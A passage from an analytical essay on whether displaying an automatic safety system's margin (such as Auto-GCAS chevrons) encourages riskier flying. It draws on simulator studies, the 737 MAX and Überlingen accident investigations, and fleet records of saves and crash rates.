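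Auto-GCAS cannot require the pilot's permission, because it has to work when the pilot is unconscious. Vogl and colleagues accept forced takeovers in emergencies such as an imminent collision, but ask for a clear justification and a quick way for the pilot to regain control. Auto-GCAS already returns control quickly, because a fly-up ends as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

### A display that made drivers wait

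He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, put 48 drivers, half experienced and half novices, in a simulator at the University of Toronto. The simulated car kept its lane and its distance from the car in front, but its automatic braking was limited to 0.3 g, so the driver had to step in if the car ahead braked hard. The drivers also had a word-matching task on a touchscreen, with an incentive of eight Canadian dollars to do it while putting safety first.

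Each driver used one of three displays. The baseline display showed only whether the automation was on. The capability display also drew up to four green bars across the road ahead. Four bars meant the automation could cope even if the car in front stopped dead, while fewer bars meant it could cope only with gentler braking. If the car in front then braked too hard for the automation, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps signalled that the driver should take over. The third display had the bars and beeps, plus a small diagram of the surrounding traffic and the paths other vehicles might take.

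Much like the chevrons, the bars continuously show how near the machine is to its limit. At that limit, the car hands control to the driver, whereas Auto-GCAS takes it from the pilot.

Each driver faced eight developing conflicts, such as a line of cars slowing behind a tractor. Three raters watched videos for signs of anticipation, meaning that the driver had acted, or had got ready to act, before the conflict became unmistakable. The odds of anticipation were 3.8 times as high with the baseline display as with the capability display. Adding the traffic diagram to the capability display raised the odds to 2.6 times those with the baseline display. None of the 16 drivers who had the capability display without the diagram acted early in any conflict, though some moved a hand or foot in readiness. These drivers were also slower to look at the cues in the traffic that warned of a conflict, and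 spent less time looking at them.

Although their display made them less watchful, the same group gave trust ratings that averaged 1.6 points higher than the baseline group's on a seven-point scale. They also found the automation more satisfying than either of the other groups did.

Yet the capability display improved safety in conflicts where the driver had to intervene. He and colleagues measured the smallest gap, in seconds, between the car and the vehicle in front, from the start of each conflict until shortly after its end. When the driver had to intervene, the gap was longest with the traffic diagram, shorter with the capability display alone and shortest with the baseline. The difference between the capability display and the baseline was only just statistically significant. In conflicts that the automation could handle, the capability display produced shorter gaps than either of the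 others.

The measures diverge because anticipation happens before a conflict begins, whereas the gap also depends on how quickly the driver responds once it has begun, and the beeps drew drivers' attention back from the touchscreen. In the simple model of expected crashes, the capability display left more conflicts for a late rescue (a higher $N$) but made each rescue more likely to succeed (a lower $p$). When the automation could cope, no beeps sounded, so drivers lost the benefit of anticipation with nothing to offset it.

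The result also depended on beeps that never failed. He and colleagues point out that real takeover requests would sometimes fail, and drivers who had stopped watching the traffic would then have little else to alert them. The experiment produced 17 collisions in 384 conflicts, too few to compare crashes directly.

The experiment's biggest limitation for Auto-GCAS is that no group had only the bars or only the beeps. If the beeps made drivers wait, they waited because they expected a timely rescue. Pilots with Auto-GCAS expect one whether or not they see chevrons, so the chevrons might add little to the problem. If the bars made drivers wait, the chevrons are more likely to make pilots wait too.

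The success of the traffic diagram suggests that pilots might benefit from seeing the terrain ahead as well as the margin. But a pilot in a steep dive has much less time to interpret a map than the Toronto drivers had to interpret the diagram. The drivers had roughly 10 to 37 seconds, depending on the conflict, between the earliest sign of trouble and its unmistakable start.

### Four weeks with a car that could refuse to change lanes

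The Toronto automation was active for most of each drive. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) tested a system that, like Auto-GCAS, stayed inactive until the driver began a dangerous manoeuvre. The 42 participants drove a moving-base simulator and repeatedly overtook slower cars on a highway. On some attempts, another vehicle was beside them or approaching fast in the next lane.

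If the driver steered towards that vehicle, the system gave an alarm and intervened. When the driver could have seen the other vehicle, the system stiffened the steering wheel, but the driver could push through the resistance. When the vehicle was hidden in the blind spot, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels and steered the car away itself.

The drivers came once a week for four weeks and faced the same four kinds of hazard each time. They had no system in the first week. In the table, a crash means that the vehicles came within one second of colliding, and a near-crash means that they came within one to two seconds.

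| Week | What the drivers had | Crashes in 168 hazards | Near-crashes among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system | 77 | 46 per cent |
| 2 | The system and a two-page description | 26 | 38 per cent |
| 3 | The system and half an hour with an illustrated manual | 8 | 19 per cent |
| 4 | The system and half an hour of practical training | 0 | 12.5 per cent |

Practice may account for some of the fall from 77 crashes to 26 with the system, and from 26 to none after training, because every driver went through the weeks in the same order. By the fourth week, drivers had already met each hazard three times and used the system twice, and they might have improved as much without training. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of training and experience. A group that practised for four weeks without instruction would have shown how much experience alone achieved.

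Practice may also explain part of the improvement between the first two weeks. The blind-spot hazards are the best evidence that the system itself helped, because the drivers could not see the other vehicle however carefully they looked. Crashes in that situation fell from 35 out of 42 to nine when the system was introduced. Of the 21 near-crashes remaining in the last week, 18 were also in the blind spot. The drivers could not override the steering there, but they still controlled the car's speed, so they had to cooperate with the automatic manoeuvre.

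The steering data support the worry that drivers may struggle against an unfamiliar intervention. In the drivers' first week with the system, their largest steering movements during a hazard averaged about 10 degrees, up from 6 degrees the week before. They then fell to 3 degrees or less. The drivers had read a description and practised twice, and an alarm sounded at each intervention, yet they still handled the wheel roughly. Muslim and Itoh attribute this to a poor understanding of what the system was doing. Because every drive with the system included both the alarm and feedback through the steering wheel, the experiment does not show whether either one eased or worsened the struggle.

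Drivers said they understood the system better each week. Their trust rose in the third week and fell slightly in the fourth, which Muslim and Itoh interpret as better calibration. This is plausible, although the small drop could also mean the novelty had worn off.

The experiment lasted long enough for drivers to change their habits, but it could hardly have detected riskier driving. The researchers told the drivers when to overtake, how fast to travel and how close to get to the slower car. The drivers also could not see or feel the crashes. Someone who had stopped checking the mirrors and gave way whenever the wheel stiffened would have had few crashes and made small steering movements, much like a driver who had learned to work with the system safely.

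### When the machine fails without saying so

Some experiments study silent failures, in which automation goes wrong without giving the person any sign. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, recruited 72 volunteers for a simulator study and kept the data from 50 valid sessions. The participants were between 19 and 39 years old. Their simulated car drove itself behind another vehicle, staying at least seven seconds from a collision, but after two to four minutes it began to follow much too closely. In half of the runs, a message to brake appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away. The other runs had no warning. Each participant drove with and without the warning, in light and heavy traffic, and the order varied.

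UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, which appears to summarise the same experiment, reports a collision probability of 6 per cent with timely warnings and up to 52 per cent without them. The warnings also affected participants' trust in the car during the session more than the traffic did. Correa-Jullian and colleagues found that participants trusted automated driving less at the end than at the beginning, which seems reasonable given that the car had tailgated in every run.

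The difference in collisions is large, but the training may account for part of it. All the participants had practised responding to the message before the test runs, so they had learned to expect it. Drivers who had never had a warning might have watched the distance more closely. This expectation makes the result more relevant to a fitted safety system, whose users also come to expect its usual signals.

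In the experiment, the simulator detected that the car was too close and could show or withhold the message. A real system cannot report a hazard it has not detected. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied this problem in a simulator with 48 participants, using augmented reality interfaces meant to help drivers anticipate hazards that the automation had missed.

People may be less likely to turn automation off if it shows them what it perceives. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that drivers in complex city traffic disengaged the automation less often when the car shared its awareness of the situation, and took no longer to respond when they had to take over. By the earlier calculation, a display that discourages pilots from switching off Auto-GCAS could do more good than harm even if it made them somewhat bolder. However, a driver who disengages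 the automation takes over only for the moment, which is much less drastic than a pilot leaving a rescue system off for a whole flight.

Explaining a takeover seems to matter less. In an experiment described in DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, drivers who were reading or writing emails received one takeover request with a comprehensible reason and one without. Eye tracking showed no major difference between the two requests, and the share of time drivers spent watching the traffic rose by about the same amount after each. This fits the view that the system should give its reasons for a fly-up afterwards, in the record, though where people look is only a rough guide to what they have understood.

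### Who set the margin

Lyons and colleagues feared that pilots would choose to fly closer to the ground. An experiment can test for this only if it lets people set their own margin and gives them a reason to keep it small. The experiments reported in the most detail generally did neither.

| Experiment | Time with the system | Who set the margin | Reward that competed with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
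| Vogl and colleagues | Four 10-minute sessions, after practice | Mostly the scenario and the workload model | None reported |
| He and colleagues | Four drives of about 6 minutes, after practice | Mostly the cruise control, fixed at 2 seconds | A small incentive to do a side task |
| Muslim and Itoh | Three weekly sessions, after one without it | Mostly the researchers' instructions | None reported |
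| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | Four runs of about 5 minutes, after practice | The simulated car, until the driver took over | None reported |

The Army pilots, the only professional aviators, saw a threshold that they had almost no way to exploit. Flying badly might have increased their workload, but they would have gained nothing from it. The drivers in the other experiments could brake or steer away from danger and had no reason to move towards it. Nobody in any of the simulators could get hurt, which might make people bolder than they would be in an aircraft, but they also had no opponent pressing them to take the risk.

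Only the Toronto drivers had a reward that conflicted with safety, and the capability display changed how they pursued it. Once warning signs had appeared in the traffic, drivers with that display spent more of their time looking at the touchscreen than the baseline group did. They gave up some safety by paying less attention to the road, but they did not choose to drive any closer to the car in front. A fighter pilot at an ordinary height could give up safety in the same way by watching a target for a few seconds longer because the chevrons had not yet appeared.

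## Accidents in which people could not see what a safety system was doing

Accident investigators can use flight and voice recorders to reconstruct, sometimes second by second, how people cope with a hidden system when their lives depend on it. Simulator experiments are a poor guide to this. The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes in five months after automatic software pushed the nose down. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157, according to Daniels (2020), in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*. The total is 346, not the 364 printed by Skraaning and colleagues, who evidently swapped two digits.

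### Why the 737 MAX had hidden software

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains why Boeing added it. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests suggested that the engines would change how the aircraft handled near a stall, when the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel enough like its predecessor for pilots to switch without simulator training. MCAS addressed both problems by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

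Like Auto-GCAS, MCAS was meant to stay idle on ordinary flights. It acted only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the angle of attack was high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds.

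Pilots could interrupt the movement with the thumb switches they use to trim the aircraft, that is, to adjust the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. But using the switches also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, points out that the original design did not limit how many times this could repeat.

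Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim out each movement. KNKT found that Boeing had tested a false activation in the simulator only up to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, and had never simulated the sensor fault that could cause one. Boeing classed the failure as "major" rather than "hazardous", so it did not have to do the more rigorous analysis that might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

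Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. Skraaning and colleagues report that documents disclosed to the US Congress show this was deliberate. Boeing had considered a light to indicate an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure light for the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. According to the minutes of one meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

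### Three flights with a bad sensor

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. When the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the whole 96-minute flight. A message also warned that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed.

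The captain knew about the new sensor. He compared the displays, decided that his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer. MCAS then began to push the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat said that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had pushed the nose down three times, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with a memorised procedure, and switched off the electric trim. Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds. According to KNKT, this crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

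These pilots survived the fault even though they had never heard of MCAS either. But because they did not understand the fault, they could not report it accurately. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light about the feel of the controls. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought those problems had caused, and did not mention that he had switched off the trim. In a separate safety report, he wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". Maintenance staff in Jakarta worked from the symptoms in the log, and the aircraft left the next morning as Lion Air flight 610 with the same sensor.

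The new captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway, and the disagreement warnings followed. He asked the first officer to do the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not, and later had trouble finding the checklist. When the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again, and extending them happened to disable MCAS. But within a few minutes the flaps were back up, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of the change.

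For the next five minutes the captain countered MCAS with the thumb switches, without telling the first officer what he was doing. After 21 activations he handed over control. The first officer, who had been reading the checklist, pressed the switches too briefly, and in less than 50 seconds the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. He eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force, but could not stop the dive. He did not know that MCAS existed or how much the captain had been doing to counter it.

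After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if a faulty sensor caused nose-down trim. Less than five months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The stick shaker started just after take-off, and the software then commanded nose-down trim four times. The crew switched off the electric trim but reported that they could not trim the aircraft by hand. As Barshi and colleagues explain, once the stabiliser has moved far enough, the aerodynamic forces are too strong for a pilot to overcome with the column or manual trim wheels. Nothing in the cockpit showed when the aircraft crossed that limit.

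Accounts differ on how well prepared this crew was. Barshi and colleagues write in an earlier paper that the crew "supposedly" knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators considered recovery impossible without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. In either case, knowing that MCAS existed was not enough, because the crew also had to act before the stabiliser had moved too far.

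### How far secrecy explains the crashes

In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe call the case "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". Their earlier report argues that Boeing assumed MCAS would always work in the background, and so designed it to go unnoticed rather than to show pilots what it was doing. When a sensor failed, the pilots had to fight a system whose purpose and behaviour they had no way to work out.

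This describes Boeing's decisions well, but MCAS did have a visible effect in the cockpit. Two large trim wheels between the pilots turned whenever it moved the stabiliser, and Boeing had counted on the pilots to notice. The captain of the Denpasar flight did notice, but he thought the speed trim system was turning the wheels.

Pilots needed to know what was moving the stabiliser because the right response depended on it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic nose-down trim. On the MAX, this still worked if the autopilot or speed trim system was moving the stabiliser, but it did not stop MCAS. The cockpit did not show which of them was active, so a pilot who pulled back could not predict whether the trim would stop.

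The pilots were also in difficulty before MCAS activated. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the confusion began with the stick shaker, which warned Lion Air 610's crew of a stall when they had too little runway left to stop and too little height to recover. Fear at such a moment makes it harder to reason through a complicated problem. The disagreement warnings that followed indicated that something was wrong on one side of the aircraft, but not which side. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that Boeing expected pilots to face an MCAS fault on its own, but the same sensor had already set off several other alarms.

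KNKT reports that Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated, 27 of them on 737s. The crews turned back on 21 flights, continued to their destination on five and diverted on three, and what the crew did on the remaining flight is unknown. Crews can therefore usually cope with a persistent stall warning, which suggests that the earlier confusion would not have caused the MAX crashes without MCAS. This is a rough check, because the list does not appear to include Lion Air 610 itself and so may leave out other flights that ended badly. KNKT also does not say how many of the crews had the other warnings.

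The stick shaker is a kind of margin display, since it indicates that the wing is close to stalling. On all three MAX flights, the sensor that triggered MCAS also drove the stick shaker, so besides having too little information about MCAS, the crews had a false indication of their margin that was very hard to ignore. The chevrons share their software with the fly-up, so they could mislead a pilot in the same way.

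### What the crews could have used

The most useful missing item was the "AOA DISAGREE" message, which should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing's certified design included it on every MAX, but the subcontractor's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing reviewed the error after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and left the correction for the next software update. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s would have expected the message if the sensors disagreed, so they could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors were fine.

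On Lion Air 610, the message would have been one more alert among many, though it would have pointed to their common cause. It could have helped more on the previous night's flight from Denpasar. KNKT thinks that flight's captain would probably have copied the message into the log, and the repair procedure for it would have led maintenance staff to the sensor. A status message could therefore have prevented the crash even if nobody on Flight 610 had seen it.

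A display of the raw sensor reading might also have helped. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the signal that MCAS received. The signal would have indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, so the observer would have concluded that the sensor was broken. This is persuasive for an observer with nothing else to do, but a pilot with a shaking control column, a checklist to find and a controller on the radio might not have looked at the display long enough to reach the same conclusion.

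Barshi and colleagues suggest a prominent indication of which system is acting, an alert, or better education. Naming MCAS on the display would have answered the question that the captain from Denpasar got wrong. But it would not have made the controls behave consistently. Moving the column against nose-up trim stopped the trim whichever system was responsible, but moving it against nose-down trim did not stop MCAS. In their later analysis, they conclude that no display could resolve this inconsistency. A pilot would still have had to remember an exception during an emergency, and removing it would have been better.

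### Whether a second sensor would have been enough

Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. In its statement on KNKT's report, Boeing said that the redesigned MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that the pilot could not overcome it with the column. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the sensors count as disagreeing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. They differed by 21 degrees on the two Lion Air flights and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would not have moved the stabiliser on any of the three flights, whether or not the pilots knew about it.

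The statistics are also a reason to use a second sensor. KNKT cites 25 stick shaker activations on 737s, mostly due to sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in ten million hours. If the two sensors failed independently, both would begin to fail in the same hour less than once in 100 trillion hours. The real risk is higher, because a single maintenance error or flock of birds could damage both, and a bad sensor can go unrepaired for several flights. But a second sensor would make false activations far less likely, which a display could not do.

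Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, though, so when they disagree MCAS can only shut itself off. The redesign replaces a false activation with a loss of protection. This is a good trade for MCAS, because an airliner rarely needs it. Auto-GCAS also does not act when its supporting equipment fails, but a fighter pilot at low level may be counting on it. Redundant sensors would reduce false fly-ups and unnecessary shutdowns, but the pilot would still need to know when protection was lost. A second sensor also would not have stopped the stick shaker on the MAX or removed the other warnings.

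The crashes do not show whether the chevrons encourage risky flying, because an airline pilot has nothing to gain by approaching the point at which MCAS acts. They are strong evidence for telling pilots that a system exists, when it has failed and how to stop it, but almost no evidence for showing them how close it is to acting.

### A controller who could not see the instruction

Sometimes the person who needs to know what a safety system is doing is not in the aircraft. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects a converging aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Unlike Auto-GCAS, it relies on the pilots to carry out its instructions.

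A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the 757's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller's screen did not show either crew's TCAS instruction. The 757's crew reported their descent by radio only seconds before the collision, and the controller did not register the message.

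Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had followed his instructions instead of those from TCAS. It also criticised the rules for being unclear about whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS. Its recommendations included developing a downlink that would automatically send TCAS instructions to controllers.

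A downlink could not have prevented the controller's first instruction, because TCAS had not yet acted. It might have prevented the second, but only if the information had reached his screen within about seven seconds and he had been looking at it. Radars that track aircraft between airports can take longer than that to update, so delay is one of the main objections to a downlink.

Supporters of a downlink argue that pilots responding to TCAS are busy and often report late or unclearly. A controller who could see the TCAS instruction would know not to contradict it and could move other traffic out of the way. Opponents reply that the screen would show the instruction, which the crew may not be following. A controller who saw "climb" beside a descending aircraft might feel obliged to intervene, which could make things worse. Lawyers and controllers also worry about when responsibility for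 keeping the aircraft apart passes to the pilots. If it passes when the pilot reports following TCAS, the controller's position is unclear when the instruction appears on the screen before that report. European researchers studied these questions for years after the collision, and some, but not all, countries have since adopted downlinks.

Aviation authorities also clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, and engineers improved its ability to reverse an instruction when one aircraft fails to comply. If pilots reliably follow the rule, a contradictory instruction from the ground does little harm, so a downlink is less useful. As with the second sensor on the MAX, the display is most valuable where the underlying system or procedure is still weak.

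### Crashes of aircraft fitted with Auto-GCAS

The crash of a fighter with Auto-GCAS would be closer evidence, provided that investigators established both the state of the system and what the pilot could know about it. Suppose the navigation system fails at night, Auto-GCAS stops working because it has no position data, and the disoriented pilot flies into the ground. If the cockpit still showed the system as available, the crash would be a strong argument for a better failure indication. If a warning had been lit for ten minutes, the crash would suggest that the warning was easy to miss or that the pilot had no good way to respond. If the pilot had switched the system off, investigators would need to find out why, perhaps by asking others in the squadron.

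Investigators can easily identify a missing message such as "AOA DISAGREE" by comparing the cockpit with the design. Harm from the chevrons would be much harder to find. With no record of how the pilot would have flown without them, investigators would probably attribute the crash to a misjudgement of height. Accident reports therefore tend to make the case for displays look stronger than it is.

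They also leave out the flights on which a hidden system worked properly. KNKT estimated that the 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the first crash, almost all of them without trouble from MCAS. Similarly, when electronic stability control quietly prevents a skid in a car, nobody writes a report about what the driver could not see.

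## Records of safety systems in service

Fleet records include the uneventful flights and drives that accident reports leave out, so researchers can use them to calculate crash rates per hour flown or per car on the road. They also cover far more people than a simulator study can. However, manufacturers rarely change a system's display without also changing what the system does, so it is hard to isolate the display's effect in these records.

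### Six ground warnings on the F-16

Before Auto-GCAS, the Air Force had fitted the F-16 with six warning systems that left the recovery to the pilot. Amy Burns, the programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite these systems. In its 2005–06 business case for Auto-GCAS, the Pentagon's Defense Safety Oversight Council reported the same result for controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). According to Niedober and colleagues, the council also concluded that only an automatic recovery could meet the Pentagon's target for reducing fighter accidents. Burns may have been relying on the council's analysis, so her statement may not be independent confirmation.

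Among fighter records, this one comes closest to testing the effect of information alone, because the warnings alerted pilots to the ground without moving the controls. It compares the same fleet before and after the warnings were introduced, and the main confounder is the kind of flying. If squadrons flew more low-level or night missions over the same years, the warnings could have prevented crashes without lowering the overall rate. Some pilots also ignored the warnings or switched them off, and others were unconscious. These are simpler explanations than pilots becoming bolder because they had the warnings, though that could also have happened.

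Terrain warnings have done much better elsewhere in aviation than in the F-16. Niedober and colleagues credit them with significantly reducing CFIT accidents, though they think the gains have levelled off. Airliner crews seldom fly toward the ground on purpose, so a terrain warning is more likely to alert them to a danger they hadn't noticed, and they usually have longer to act on it. The F-16 record is therefore weak evidence against warnings in general. It is also weak evidence about the chevrons, because they signal a recovery that will happen whether or not the pilot responds.

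### Aircraft and pilots saved

Officials measure the success of Auto-GCAS mostly by counting saves, meaning flights on which they believe the system prevented a crash. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports the fourth save in May 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the software. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved up to July 2020, and its later summary raises the total to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports her total, the most recent, as at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

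According to these figures, the system saved ten aircraft in less than six years and only about two more in the following six. Pilots may have had fewer close calls, or the official total may be out of date. The second explanation seems likely, because Galaor's figure matches the one on Lockheed Martin's website, parts of which date from about 2019.

The F-35 has a much shorter record. Asia Times reported that 92 per cent of the Air Force's and Air National Guard's F-35As had the software by late July 2020, with no saves so far. Popular Science's 2022 article *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* puts the share at nearly 100 per cent. Lockheed's tally at that time included saves only on the F-16 and the F-22. The lack of F-35 saves is not a sign of failure, because the programme office's estimate of more than 26 prevented ground collisions covers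 the whole service life of a fleet that Lockheed expects to exceed 3,200 aircraft.

Counting saves is also partly a matter of judgement. The Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three saves on the F-22, but Lockheed accepts only one, citing an analysis by a Pentagon safety office. One of the disputed saves happened over the Gulf of Mexico in December 2016. A disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet a minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet. He levelled out at 1,430 feet without an automatic recovery, so any save was due to the alert.

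The F-22's software protects a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, rather than scanning the terrain. An F-22 pilot can therefore tell roughly how close the threshold is by reading the altimeter, which an F-16 pilot cannot do. If seeing the threshold encouraged low flying, F-22 pilots might fly closer to theirs than F-16 pilots do. But the two aircraft also differ in their missions and recovery calculations, so comparing their saves would not isolate the effect of seeing the threshold.

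### Why more saves may not mean more safety

In the simple model of expected crashes, with $N$ uncorrected approaches and a failure chance of $p$, the expected number of saves is

$$S = N(1-p).$$

In the invented case where a display made pilots bolder, $N$ was 15 and $p$ was 0.015, which gives 14.8 saves and 0.225 crashes. In the case where the chevrons prompted pilots to pull up themselves, $N$ was 8 and $p$ was 0.02, which gives 7.8 saves and 0.16 crashes. The second fleet is safer but has about half as many saves, because officials would not normally count it as a save when a pilot sees the chevrons closing and pulls up in time.

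Improving the system can also raise the count, for instance if engineers extend its protection to manoeuvres in which it used to stay inactive. But once the system works nearly every time, further improvement adds very few saves. Cutting $p$ from 0.02 to 0.015 with $N$ at 10 raises saves only from 9.8 to 9.85. A rising count then mostly reflects an increase in the number of dangerous approaches, whether because pilots have become bolder or because more aircraft have the system.

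The saves can still rule out an enormous increase in risk-taking. DefenceTalk gives a baseline of 34 F-16 crashes into terrain from 1992 to 2004, or about 2.6 a year. There were ten saves up to July 2020, or about 1.8 a year, in roughly two-thirds of the F-16 fleet. If pilots had made 50 times as many dangerous approaches, as strict risk homeostasis would require in the model, the Air Force would have had dozens of saves every year. The saves cannot rule out a rise of 50 per cent, because chance alone makes a count of ten consistent with an expected number from about five to 18, and because the Air Force had a larger F-16 fleet in the 1990s.

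Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected Auto-GCAS to save ten lives and upwards of 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. The system's 12 saves are still below the forecast for aircraft, so the comparison gives no sign of extra danger. The count of pilots saved passed ten by 2020, but it was made on a different basis from the forecast. The forecast has about 0.7 deaths for every aircraft lost, the same ratio as in the crashes from 1992 to 2004, so the Air Force evidently assumed that some pilots would have survived a crash. The official count includes everyone aboard a saved aircraft, on the assumption that all of them would have died.

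A count of saves also needs a denominator, such as flying hours. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme for the Air Force in 2003, found an earlier study of fighter crashes unusable because it lacked one. After obtaining flying hours, he could show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated. To learn whether pilots now fly closer to the ground, analysts would also need to know how many hours pilots spent at low level and how close they came to the ground when nothing went wrong.

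The totals combine saves that had different causes. In *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes how the student who passed out over Arizona woke to his instructor shouting "recover" and pulled back on the stick after the system had already begun to roll the aircraft. A display could not have affected him while he was unconscious. In the first save, the pilot was conscious and diving steeply to fire at a target on the ground.

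### Crash rates before and after Auto-GCAS

The rate of ground crashes would be a better measure than the number of saves. Before the system entered service, a test pilot predicted that the rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) would drop "to nearly zero", according to Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot on the Air Force Research Laboratory's staff, said in the laboratory's later account that the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the newer F-16s.

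If Price is right, Auto-GCAS has made these aircraft much safer, but that does not settle whether to display the system's state to pilots. In the model, a fleet with $N$ of 10 and $p$ of 0.02 should expect 0.2 crashes, and has about an 82 per cent chance of having none. If pilots made twice as many dangerous approaches, the chance of having none would still be 67 per cent. Risky flying could easily double without showing up in accident records for years.

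Total accident figures are even less useful. PBS NewsHour's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025), an Associated Press report, found that the rate of severe accidents per flight hour across the US military rose by 55 per cent in four years. That rate includes helicopter accidents, mechanical failures and much else, so someone who used it to compare Auto-GCAS's early years with 2024 might conclude that the system had made flying more dangerous.

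Fleets without the system offer a rough comparison. Taiwan's F-16s did not yet have it when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports two earlier fatal crashes, in 2020 and 2022, after pilots lost consciousness. In December 2025 another Taiwanese pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's calls roused him. These cases mainly involve unconsciousness, so they are good evidence for automatic recovery but reveal little about the chevrons. Taiwan's pilots also differ from American ones in training and missions. Older American F-16s, which got the system years after the newer ones, are a closer match, though Guard and Reserve units flew most of them.

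More fleets will soon have records from before and after the installation of Auto GCAS. Taiwan aims to finish fitting its F-16s with the system by the end of 2027, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy is about to begin installing it on two of its aircraft types. But in each case the pilots will get the automatic fly-up and any accompanying display together, so the records won't separate the effect of the display from that of the fly-up.

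### Stability control and emergency braking

Cars provide much larger samples. Electronic stability control, for example, works largely unnoticed by drivers. In *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (2010), Charles Farmer compared American cars that had it as standard with earlier versions of the same models that did not. He estimated that it cut the risk of a fatal crash by 33 per cent overall, and by 49 per cent for fatal single-vehicle crashes. The main confounder is that the later cars were newer and may have had other improvements. Even so, a system with no margin display can clearly do a lot of good without drivers cancelling out the benefit by taking more risks.

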